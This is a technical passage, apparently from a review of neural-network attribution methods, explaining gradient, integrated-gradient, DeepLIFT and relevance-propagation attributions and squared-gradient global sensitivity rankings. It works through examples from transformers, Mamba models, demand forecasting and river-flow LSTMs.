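For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the results by eye, because they had no ground truth, and they present their explanation of the noise in the original maps as a conjecture. The averaged maps look cleaner but are not necessarily more accurate. Adding independent noise to a series of hourly temperatures also makes it jump up and down in a way real weather doesn't. Averaging can't repair a flaw in the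 score itself, either. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that SmoothGrad responds to transformations of the input just as the underlying method does.

### Saturated units

SmoothGrad considers a wider neighbourhood, but a model may be flat over a much wider one still. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of a small network that computes

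$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - u - v).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $u + v$ rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. At $u = v = 1$ both sensitivities are zero, although these two inputs have raised the output to 1. Removing inputs one at a time also fails to reveal their contribution, because either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

Recurrent networks are prone to this problem because of their squashing functions. A hyperbolic tangent unit with an input of 3 outputs 0.995, and its slope there is about 0.01. If a very hot afternoon raises the unit's input to 3, the derivative passed back through it is about a hundredth of what it would be at an input of 0.

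The small gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since a slightly cooler afternoon would hardly have changed the forecast. It is misleading only as a measure of how much the temperature contributed to the high forecast.

Saturation is also common in practice. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the brightness of thirty random photographs from zero to its original level. An object-recognition network's score for its top class flattened out for all thirty, in most cases at about a fifth of the original brightness. The raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, also flattened.

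For one photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the network's score for the correct class rose from 0.994 to 0.997. They suspect that gradients for important features shrink only after the network has learned those features well. If so, a well-trained network may have small gradients for the inputs it relies on most.

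### Gradient times input

Four methods try to measure contribution instead. The simplest multiplies each sensitivity by the value of its input:

$$c_j = x_j\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input is exact for a linear model and a reference of zero, but it doesn't solve the saturation problem, since the product is zero whenever the gradient is zero. Inputs with a value of zero also get no credit. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball never shows up in the result.

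The choice of units affects contributions less than it affects sensitivities, because a change of scale cancels out and only a change of the zero point alters the result. A reading of 20 degrees Celsius with a sensitivity of 2 megawatts per degree contributes 40 megawatts, but the same reading in Fahrenheit, 68 degrees with a sensitivity of 1.11, contributes about 76.

Gradient times input can also change abruptly at a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU that computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. As $x$ rises just past 10, the output stays close to zero, but the contribution assigned to $x$ jumps from 0 to about 10, which the constant term of −10 offsets.

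### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replace the gradient at the input with an average of gradients along a straight line. The line starts at a reference input $x'$, which they call the baseline:

$$c_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

In the saturated network above, with a baseline of $u = v = 0$, both sensitivities are 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. Each input therefore contributes 0.5, and the contributions add up to the output of 1. The contributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

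In practice, a program adds up gradients at a finite number of points, which Sundararajan and colleagues put between 20 and 300. One can check the accuracy by comparing the sum of the contributions with the difference between the two outputs.

The main weakness is the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the output is close to zero, such as a black image, but hourly temperatures have no obvious equivalent. If the baseline is last year's average readings, the contributions explain why the forecast differs from the forecast for an average day, and if it is yesterday's readings, they explain what has changed since yesterday. An input equal to its baseline always gets a contribution of zero, so with the average baseline, an exactly average temperature gets no contribution even if the forecast is very sensitive to it.

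Even with an agreed baseline, how to divide the credit can be debatable. For $y = \min(u, v)$ with $u = 1$, $v = 3$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign all the credit to $u$, because $u$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which inputs can change from baseline to actual value, give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

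### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, also compares the input with a reference, but needs only one backward pass. The program first runs the model on both inputs and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. For a unit with input $z$ and output $g(z)$, it then replaces the slope with the ratio of the two differences, the multiplier:

$$m = \frac{\Delta g}{\Delta z} = \frac{g(z) - g(z^0)}{z - z^0}.$$

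Multipliers combine backwards through the network as derivatives do, and an input's contribution is its multiplier times its difference from the reference. In the saturated network, the quantity inside the maximum falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 0.5, even though its slope is 0. Each input again contributes 0.5.

The method's drawback is that the result depends on how the network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different contributions. The following two functions are such a pair:

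$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,u) - 1 - \max(0,v)\big), \qquad \max\big(0,\ \max(0,u-1) - \max(0,v)\big).$$

At $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, both versions equal 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives $u$ and $v$ contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the left version, and 2 and −1 in the right version. Ordinary gradients and integrated gradients are the same for both versions because they depend only on the function.

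The ratio rule also assigns all the credit for $\min(u,v)$ to the smaller input. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, splits the credit equally by handling positive and negative influences on a unit separately, but it can give credit to small fluctuations that never push a unit over its threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues expected DeepLIFT to be especially useful for recurrent networks because of their saturating units, but in 2017 they listed its application to these networks as an open question.

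### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output value itself and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. These shares are the units' relevance. If a unit computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$, each unit below receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum:

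$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what $\epsilon$ and the constants $b_j$ absorb.

LRP passes relevance through a squashing function unchanged. For the hyperbolic tangent unit with an input of 3, it passes on the full 0.995, while gradient times input gives 0.03. LRP fails on the saturated ReLU network because the hidden unit there has a value of zero, so the constant 1 absorbs all the relevance and both inputs get none. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. This holds for ReLU networks but not in general, as the hyperbolic tangent example shows.

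LSTMs need a further rule because they multiply gates by content. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give all the relevance of such a product to the content and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already determined, in the forward pass, how much content got through. But under this rule, a humidity reading that affects the forecast only by shifting the forget gate gets no relevance, even though its sensitivity may be large.

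Arras and colleagues applied the rule to an LSTM that rated film reviews. For the class "very negative", LRP marked the word "thrilling" as evidence against the class, while the squared gradient gave it a fairly high score. Some of this difference arises because squaring removes the sign. But a signed gradient still shows only which way the output would move if the input increased, not whether the input raised or lowered the output.

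### Transformers

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) finds that attention heads and layer normalisation make gradient-based explanations of transformers unreliable. Layer normalisation rescales the vector at each position to a standard mean and spread. If every component of the vector grows by 1 per cent, normalisation cancels the change, so the products of gradient and input over the vector sum to zero, however much relevance arrives from the layer above. Attention instead doubles the total, because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and gradient times input assigns the full amount of a product $ab$ to each factor.

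The 2022 method restores the total by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in the normalisation as constants during the backward pass. All the relevance then passes through the values, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes. The method therefore misses any effect an input has by changing where the model attends. In BERT, for instance, it would assign no relevance to the route Du and colleagues found through the keys.

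*AttnLRP* (2024) keeps the route by giving half of a product's relevance to each factor. The attention weights' half then has to pass through the softmax, the function that turns match scores $z_i$ into weights $a_i$ that add up to one. If the weights have relevance $R'_i$, the scores receive

$$R_i = z_i\Big(R'_i - a_i\sum_k R'_k\Big).$$

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, describe these rules as conserving relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, say that the softmax rule does not conserve it, and a small example confirms this. A softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the larger weight has a relevance of 1 and the smaller one 0, the rule passes only 0.27 back to the scores. Arras and colleagues defend the loss by arguing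 that a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output resembles a constant term.

Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. demonstrate this with $y = x_1x_2x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. A network that multiplies the first two inputs first gives them relevances of 6 each and the third 12. A network that starts with the last two gives 12, 6 and 6. It remains unclear whether attention weights should be treated as constant. When You et al. did so, relevances agreed better with the effect of deleting words from BERT's input, whereas Arras et al. found that AttnLRP did better on Llama 3 and worse on GPT-2.

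Programmers don't need to write a separate backward pass for either version. Arras and colleagues rewrite parts of the model so that the outputs stay the same but the gradients change. For AttnLRP, they replace the product $ab$ with

$$\tfrac12\,ab + \big[\tfrac12\,ab\big]_{\text{const}},$$

where the software treats the bracketed part as a constant when it differentiates. Ordinary back-propagation now gives half the usual gradient, and multiplying it by the input yields exactly the AttnLRP relevance. This ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing software in their tests.

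Other recent work extends the rules or changes where they apply:

- Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, observe that earlier rules ignore positional encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where in the sequence an item stands. If the model adds a position vector to each input vector, the position accounts for part of the sum and should get part of the relevance. In a demand forecaster, this would separate the effect of the 3 p.m. reading from the effect of its being the 3 p.m. reading.
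- Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. Their program covered 99.92 per cent of the operations in 15 models, including Mamba, without any code specific to a model.
- *RelP* (2025) applies relevance rules to a language model's internal components, where ordinary gradients give noisy estimates of what would happen if one replaced a component's activity.
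- *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) simplifies normalisation further and passes relevance through it unchanged.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses input times a modified gradient as a substitute for the average squared gradient in transformers that forecast time series. The two can rank inputs differently because the first measures how much an input contributes to the prediction, while the second measures how sensitive the prediction is to that input.

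### Mamba-type models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found three places in Mamba where gradient times input does not add up to the output. One is the state update, where they hold the input-dependent matrices fixed. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which discusses Mamba models for images, notes that this makes the recurrence linear and that it then poses no further difficulty.

Gradient times input also does not equal the output of the activation function SiLU, which computes $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18. The extra 0.42 comes from the effect of $x$ on $\sigma(x)$, which the derivative includes. *MambaLRP* treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, which brings the product back to 1.76.

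Finally, each Mamba block multiplies the output of its state-space layer by a gate that also depends on the input. As in attention, this doubles the total. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treated half of the product as a constant instead of giving all the relevance to one factor, as the LSTM rule does. They chose this because it stays closer to the direction of the original gradient and did better when they compared the options. With all three changes, the contributions nearly added up to the output, and constant terms in the model accounted for the remaining gap.

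### Which output of a classifier to explain

A regression model has an obvious output to differentiate. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit $f_i$, and then turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}.$$

Many studies rank inputs by the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this method can give any ranking, even when the model's predictions stay the same. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which leaves every probability unchanged. But it also adds the gradient of $g$ to the gradient of each logit, and that gradient can be anything.

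Suppose a lender's model has the logits $f_1 = 2u + v$ for refusal and $f_2 = 0$ for approval. The refusal logit's sensitivity is 2 to $u$ and 1 to $v$, so $u$ ranks first. Adding $g = -2u + 5v$ to both logits gives $f_1 = 6v$ and $f_2 = -2u + 5v$. The model makes the same decisions with the same probabilities, but the refusal logit no longer depends on $u$.

Training doesn't rule out such a shift, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Logit gradients often look sensible anyway, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because they reflect an implicit model, contained in the logits, of what the data in each class look like. In their experiments, the gradients became more informative when training brought this implicit model closer to the real data, and less informative when training moved it further away. On this view, a logit gradient may highlight what is typical of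 a class even if the classifier doesn't use it to tell the classes apart.

Differentiating the probability avoids the problem:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = p_i\Big(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_j}\Big).$$

The gradient of $g$ appears in both terms in the bracket and cancels. For one prediction, $p_i$ is the same for every input, so the logarithm of the probability gives the same ranking and avoids the very small numbers that occur when $p_i$ is close to 0.

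Contributions are more awkward, because a probability can saturate. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a probability that depends on $x_1 + x_2$ through a squashing function and equals 0.5 at the reference of zero. With $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability is almost 1 and $x_1$ contributes 0.5. With both inputs at 100, each contributes only 0.25, so the contribution of $x_1$ halves although its value doubles. They therefore prefer to compute contributions to the logits and subtract the average contribution over all classes. The subtraction also removes any shared $g$.

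One can also explain the difference between two logits. In their 2025 tests on language models, Arras and colleagues explained the score of a singular verb minus that of the plural, or the reverse. In the lender's case, the difference is $2u + v$ both before and after the shift, and explaining it answers the applicant's question of why the model favoured refusal over approval. With more than two classes, the ranking depends on which alternative one compares against.

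## Ranking inputs over a whole dataset with squared gradients

A global ranking needs one score per input for the whole dataset. The usual procedure is to compute the sensitivities for every sample, square them, average the squares and take the root. With $s_j(x^i)$ for the sensitivity to input $j$ on sample $x^i$, the root-mean-square sensitivity over $n$ samples is

$$r_j = \sqrt{\frac{s_j(x^1)^2 + \dots + s_j(x^n)^2}{n}}.$$

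In a sequential model, $j$ can be a single cell, such as the load one hour before the forecast, or a fixed property that the model receives at every step, such as the size of the city. A variable with 24 hourly cells has 24 values of $r_j$, which the analyst still has to combine.

Horel and colleagues convert each $r_j$ to a percentage of the sum of these scores over all inputs. Their local score uses squared gradients without taking the square root, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

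Squaring the gradients keeps effects of opposite sign from cancelling. One extra degree might raise electricity demand by 2 megawatts in July, when people use air conditioning, and lower it by 2 in January, when they heat their homes. Over equal numbers of such days, the average sensitivity is zero, but the root mean square is 2. The signed average is still worth computing because it lets us split the mean square into the square of the average and the variance of the sensitivities. *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2025) treats a non-zero average with a standard deviation near zero as a sign that the output depends linearly on the input.

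The root mean square also predicts how much measurement errors change the output. If the thermometer makes small independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and $r_j$ is 2 megawatts per degree, the errors will change the forecasts by about 0.2 megawatts in root mean square.

### Absolute values, squares and maxima

Many researchers average absolute values instead of squares. Pizarroso and colleagues treat both as members of one family, the alpha-means:

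$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac{|s_j(x^1)|^{\alpha} + \dots + |s_j(x^n)|^{\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \ge 1.$$

$M_\alpha$ is the mean absolute sensitivity when $\alpha = 1$ and the root mean square sensitivity when $\alpha = 2$. It approaches the largest absolute sensitivity in the dataset as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. For a given input, $M_\alpha$ never falls as $\alpha$ rises, because larger exponents give more weight to the samples with the largest absolute sensitivities.

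The ranking can depend on how the sensitivities are combined over the dataset. One test function contains the terms $X_1^2 + 2X_2$, with 50,000 samples drawn from standard normal distributions. The sensitivity to $X_2$ is always 2, while the sensitivity to $X_1$ is $2X_1$. The mean absolute value ranks $X_2$ first, at 2 against 1.6. The root mean square is about 2 for both inputs, and the maximum ranks $X_1$ first, at about 8.5 against 2.

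Pizarroso and colleagues derive the whole family by asking how far a model's outputs can move when input $j$ changes slightly in every sample. If each sample's value can move by up to the same small amount, the largest possible sum of absolute output changes is proportional to the mean absolute sensitivity. Squaring the output changes before adding them, then taking the root of the sum, gives the root mean square instead. The maximum applies when a fixed total change can be distributed freely over the samples, since the largest effect then comes from applying it all to the most sensitive one. So the root mean square suits a user who cares about squared forecast errors and expects every reading to be slightly off. Plotting $M_\alpha$ against $\alpha$ can also reveal an input that matters only in part of its range.

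### Scaling the inputs

All these scores depend on the inputs' units, as local sensitivities do, and the usual remedy is again to standardise each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some researchers instead scale each input to run from 0 to 1, which multiplies its sensitivity by its range and so favours inputs with rare extremes. Saadatfar, Eshghi and Behdani (2026) scaled the daily flow of an Iranian river this way in *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction*. The flow averaged 6.1 cubic metres per second and peaked at 86.3, so one scaled unit of flow is a change of about fourteen times the average, while one scaled unit of temperature is the difference between the coldest and warmest days.

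A nonlinear change of scale can distort the ranking more. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) considers $y = x_1 + x_2$ with standard normal inputs, where both root-mean-square sensitivities are 1. Replacing each input with its percentile, and adjusting the function so that the outputs stay the same, makes both sensitivities infinite, because a tiny change in percentile near the ends of the distribution corresponds to a huge change in the original value. If only some inputs were converted to percentiles, the ranking would depend more on the preprocessing than on the model.

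### Squared gradients and the variance of the output

A different way to define global importance is by how much of the output's variation an input causes. The total Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measures this for independent inputs:

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} = \frac{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(x)\mid \text{all inputs except } x_j)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The index is the variance of the output when only $x_j$ varies, averaged over all settings of the other inputs and divided by the output's total variance. When inputs interact, the indices can add up to more than 1, because an interaction counts in full toward the index of every input involved.

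Estimating the indices takes many runs of the model. According to Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, the standard method needs $N(d+1)$ runs for $d$ inputs and $N$ sampled points, which comes to 73,000 runs for the 72 readings of the demand example and 1,000 points. The gradients at 1,000 points need only 1,000 backward passes. They also provide an upper limit on the index:

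$$S_j^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{C_j\, r_j^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The constant $C_j$ depends only on the distribution of $x_j$. It is $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ for a uniform distribution between $a$ and $b$, and $\sigma^2$ for a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For standardised normal inputs, the limit is the squared root-mean-square sensitivity divided by the output variance.

The proof, which Roustant and colleagues give in a few lines, reduces the problem to one variable:

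1. Fix all inputs except $x_j$, and subtract from $f$ its average over $x_j$. The remainder $u(x_j)$ has a mean of zero. Its slope is still $\partial f/\partial x_j$, because the subtracted average doesn't depend on $x_j$.
2. Apply the Poincaré inequality, which limits the size of a zero-mean function by the size of its slope: $\mathbb E[u^2] \le C_j\,\mathbb E[(u')^2]$.
3. Average both sides over the other inputs and divide by the output variance.

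The second step relies on independence, which guarantees that $x_j$ has the same distribution, and so the same $C_j$, whatever values the other inputs are fixed at.

The constant for a uniform input between 0 and 1 comes from writing $u$ as a sum of waves $\cos(k\pi x)$ with $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ Differentiating multiplies the mean square of the $k$-th wave by $(k\pi)^2$, which is at least $\pi^2$. For normal inputs, polynomials replace the waves, and the linear one has the smallest factor, $1/\sigma^2$. The limit is therefore exact if the inputs are normal and the output is linear in $x_j$, but it is 22 per cent too high for a linear output if the input is uniform.

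The more an output oscillates, the further the limit lies above the true index, since faster oscillations have steeper slopes for the same variance. A large $r_j$ therefore doesn't prove that an input has a large effect on the output's variance, though a small $r_j$ rules one out. Kucherenko and Iooss recommend the measure for finding inputs that are safe to ignore, but warn that for highly nonlinear models it can rank the influential inputs very differently from the Sobol index.

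In one example, a product of eight terms, the first input has an index of 0.79 and an upper limit of 3.8, which is useless because no index can exceed 1. The last four inputs have upper limits of 0.0005, so they clearly don't matter. The ranking happens to be correct here because all eight terms have the same shape and differ only in scale.

The signed average can sometimes supply the missing proof of importance. Kucherenko and Iooss also give a lower limit for normal inputs. With standardised inputs and $w_j$ for the average signed sensitivity, the two limits combine into

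$$\frac{w_j^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))} \le S_j^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{r_j^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}.$$

The two averages differ by the variance of the sensitivity divided by the variance of the output. If the model's sensitivity to an input is nearly the same on every sample, they determine that input's index almost exactly.

### When a small value is not safe

Even the reassuring half of the result depends on conditions, one of which is a sample large enough to estimate $r_j$. For a test function with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that the estimated limits could fall below the true indices with fewer than 30 samples. A model with a narrow steep region may need many more samples.

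The input's distribution must also have no gaps. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input that is uniform on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A function can be flat on both intervals and rise only between them. Its slope is then zero at every possible sample, although its output varies, so no constant $C_j$ exists.

On-off inputs have such a gap. Suppose a demand model contains a holiday indicator $h$, which is 0 or 1, and computes $1/(1+e^{-20(h-0.5)})$. The result is almost 0 on working days and almost 1 on holidays, but the slope at both points is only 0.0009. The data contain only these two points, so the average squared gradient misses the rise between them. Horel and colleagues write that their measures suit categorical inputs because the network treats these as continuous numbers, but the average still includes only the gradients at 0 and 1. Switching the indicator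 and comparing the two outputs is safer for such inputs.

Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common, also lack a constant. *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) addresses this by weighting the squared gradients differently across the input's range. Weights can also tighten the limit where an unweighted one exists. For a uniform input between 0 and 1, for instance, Kucherenko and Iooss use the weight $x_j(1-x_j)/2$, which makes the limit exact for linear functions. This weight is small near the ends of the range, where a rise in the function separates only a few samples from the rest.

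Independence is the hardest condition to meet in sequential data, because the temperature at 3 p.m. is close to the temperature at 2 p.m. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the limits to inputs that fall into mutually independent groups, with dependence allowed inside each group, and applies them to a flood model. This would help little with the demand forecast, because temperature, humidity and load all depend on one another, so all 72 readings would form a single group.

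### Two worked examples

Horel and colleagues tested their score on data from a known formula,

$$Y = \cos X_1 + \sin X_2 + 2X_3 + X_4 + \tfrac{1}{100}X_5 + \varepsilon,$$

with independent standard normal inputs and noise of variance 0.01. They generated 10,000 observations, trained a network with two hidden layers on 85 per cent of them, and reached a mean squared error of 0.0127 on the rest, close to the noise level. The network's score for $X_3$ was twice that for $X_4$, the scores for $X_1$ and $X_2$ were about equal, and the score for $X_5$ was negligible.

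The exact values for the formula come from a few integrals. For example, the mean square of $\sin X$ for a standard normal $X$ is $(1-e^{-2})/2 \approx 0.432$. The output variance in the table excludes the noise.

| Term | Root-mean-square sensitivity | Share of sensitivity (%) | Share of output variance (%) | Upper limit from squared gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos X_1$ | 0.66 | 15 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
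| $\sin X_2$ | 0.75 | 17 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| $2X_3$ | 2 | 45 | 71 | 71 |
| $X_4$ | 1 | 23 | 18 | 18 |
| $X_5/100$ | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Both measures rank the inputs in the same order, but the percentages differ a great deal. Taking the 45 per cent for $X_3$ as its share of the variation in $Y$ would badly underestimate that share. Most of the discrepancy comes from taking the root before computing the shares. Without the root, $X_3$ would have 67 per cent and $X_1$ 7 per cent. The rest comes from the curvature of the cosine and the sine, whose slopes are large compared with the variation they produce.

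With more curvature the order itself reverses. Take

$$y = x_1 + 0.2\sin(10x_2)$$

with standard normal inputs. The sensitivity to $x_2$ is $2\cos(10x_2)$, which has a root mean square of 1.41, against 1 for $x_1$. By gradients, $x_2$ ranks first. Its term never moves the output by more than 0.2, however, and has a variance of only 0.02, a fiftieth of the variance due to $x_1$. The upper limit for $x_2$ is 196 per cent and its true share 2 per cent.

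Both rankings are correct, but they serve different purposes. If both readings contain errors of a thousandth, the errors in $x_2$ distort the output more. But $x_1$ is a much better choice for someone who can measure only one of the two inputs.

### Testing whether a sensitivity is zero

A trained network has slightly non-zero slopes even for an input that has no effect in reality, because it fits some of the noise in its training data. To judge whether a small $r_j$ means anything, one needs to know how large it could become by chance. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, developed a test for this. Its null hypothesis concerns the true relationship $f_0$ between inputs and outcome, which the network only approximates:

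$$H_0:\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[\,(\partial_j f_0(x))^2\,\big] = 0.$$

Here $\partial_j f_0$ is the derivative of the true relationship with respect to $x_j$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs over which the test averages, usually that of the data. The test statistic is the network's $r_j^2$. As the sample grows and the network gains hidden units at a suitable rate, the rescaled difference between the network and the true relationship behaves like a random function with a known distribution. Under the null hypothesis, the rescaled $r_j^2$ behaves like the mean squared slope of that random function, which Horel and Giesecke express as a mixture of chi-square variables. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the rescaled $r_j^2$ exceeds the 95th percentile of the mixture's distribution.

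They tried two ways of computing the percentile. The first sums a long series and requires an unknown constant, which they estimated by adding pure noise inputs to the data and retraining. The second draws 500 networks with random weights to represent the set of possible functions.

For a simulation they used eight independent inputs, uniform between −1 and 1, and the formula

$$Y = 8 + X_1^2 + X_2X_3 + \cos X_4 + e^{X_5X_6} + 0.1X_7 + \varepsilon,$$

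in which $X_8$ plays no part. A network with 25 hidden units, trained on 100,000 samples, had mean squared sensitivities close to the exact ones, such as 1.31 for $X_1$ (exactly 1.33) and 0.0101 for $X_7$ (exactly 0.01). For $X_8$ the figure was 0.000004.

Horel and Giesecke then repeated the test on 250 datasets. Both versions detected all seven relevant inputs every time, while a $t$-test in a linear regression reliably detected only $X_7$, the one input with a linear effect of its own. The series version also found the irrelevant $X_8$ significant in 35 per cent of the datasets, when a test at the 5 per cent level should do so in 5 per cent. The version with random networks never did. Horel and Giesecke call that result perfect, but a correct 5 per cent test would almost certainly have produced some false positives in 250 attempts. The threshold is evidently too high, which could hide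 weak effects. The simulation could not reveal this problem, because even the weakest relevant input had a statistic more than 2,000 times that of $X_8$.

The same simulation contains a reversal like the one in the sine example. Squared gradients rank $X_1$ first, with 1.31 against 0.48 for $X_5$ and $X_6$. Horel and Giesecke also retrained the network without one input at a time. Removing either $X_5$ or $X_6$ raised the loss by 0.130, and removing either $X_2$ or $X_3$ raised it by 0.112, but removing $X_1$ raised it by only 0.089. This last figure matches the variance of $X_1^2$, which is $4/45$. When the inputs are independent and the network fits well, the rise in loss measures how much of the output variance depends on the removed input. $X_1$ has large squared gradients because $X_1^2$ is steep near the ends of its range, but its variance is modest.

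The real-data example uses 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with 68 standardised inputs. The previous sale price had the largest statistic (1.64), followed by land area (1.62) and month of sale (1.34). The floor area of the house came tenth, with 0.06. The test found only four of the 68 inputs insignificant. With so many samples, almost any effect is detectable, so significance hardly narrows down the list, and the inputs have to be ranked by the size of $r_j$.

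The theory does not yet cover deep sequential models. It requires a single hidden layer because known bounds on the complexity of deeper networks are too loose for the proof. *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks* (2022), which tests the same hypothesis in genetic data with a different method, also uses networks with one hidden layer. Horel and Giesecke also assume independent samples, but consecutive forecasts from a time series share most of their inputs. Users of recurrent networks can still add a few artificial noise series, retrain, and see which real inputs score no higher than the noise. This gives a rough benchmark without a guaranteed error rate.

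### Rivers

Hydrologists have used global gradient rankings on large sequential datasets. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (Kratzert and colleagues, 2019) trained a single LSTM to predict the daily flow of rivers in 531 US basins. Its inputs were 270 days of weather data and 27 fixed attributes of each basin, such as its area, elevation and soil. In this version of the LSTM, only the fixed attributes control the input gate, so they determine which memory cells the model uses for each basin.

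They ranked only the 27 attributes and left out the weather series. For each basin, they computed the derivative of each day's predicted flow with respect to each standardised attribute, and averaged the absolute values over a ten-year period that the model had not trained on. They then rescaled each basin's scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them over the basins. Mean precipitation came first with 0.68, followed by aridity with 0.56, area with 0.50 and mean elevation with 0.46. Most soil and vegetation attributes were near the bottom, with scores around 0.2.

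The rescaling stops basins with large flows from dominating the result, but it can also change the order of the attributes. Suppose attributes $a$, $b$ and $c$ have mean absolute sensitivities of 10, 8 and 0 in a wet basin and 0.1, 1 and 0 in a dry one. Before rescaling, $a$ ranks first with an average of 5.05, against 4.5 for $b$. After rescaling, $b$ ranks first with 0.9, against 0.55 for $a$. The published scores therefore describe an attribute's typical standing within a basin, not how many cubic metres per second it accounts for.

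Kratzert and colleagues trained the model eight times from different random starting points. The exact ranks varied slightly, but climate and topography always ranked above soil and vegetation. The order of these broad groups therefore seems reliable, but a difference such as 0.27 against 0.26 between neighbouring attributes is probably too small to interpret. The most influential attribute also varied by region. It was topography in many Appalachian basins and aridity in the central Great Plains.

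In a separate experiment, the team tested whether the model's accuracy depends on the attributes by adding random noise as large as the attributes' standard deviation. The median accuracy score fell from 0.71 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. This confirms that the attributes matter as a group, but it doesn't test their order, because the noise affected all of them at once. *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* (2019) later reused the trained models and averaged the absolute gradients separately over days of very low and very high flow.

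The 2026 Iranian study used much less data, 1,604 daily samples from the first half of each year from 2010 to 2018. Saadatfar and colleagues combined five LSTMs that read between two and six days of measurements, and averaged absolute gradients over randomly chosen test samples. The top three of the 17 inputs all described recent flow: its standard deviation over three days, its three-day average, and the previous day's value. The four precipitation inputs ranked 13th to 16th.

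Scaling by range may have raised the ranks of the flow inputs, because peak flow is far above the average. It can't explain why precipitation ranks low, since precipitation also has rare extremes and would have benefited from the same scaling. A more likely reason is that recent flow already reflects most of the rain that has fallen, so the precipitation inputs add little information.

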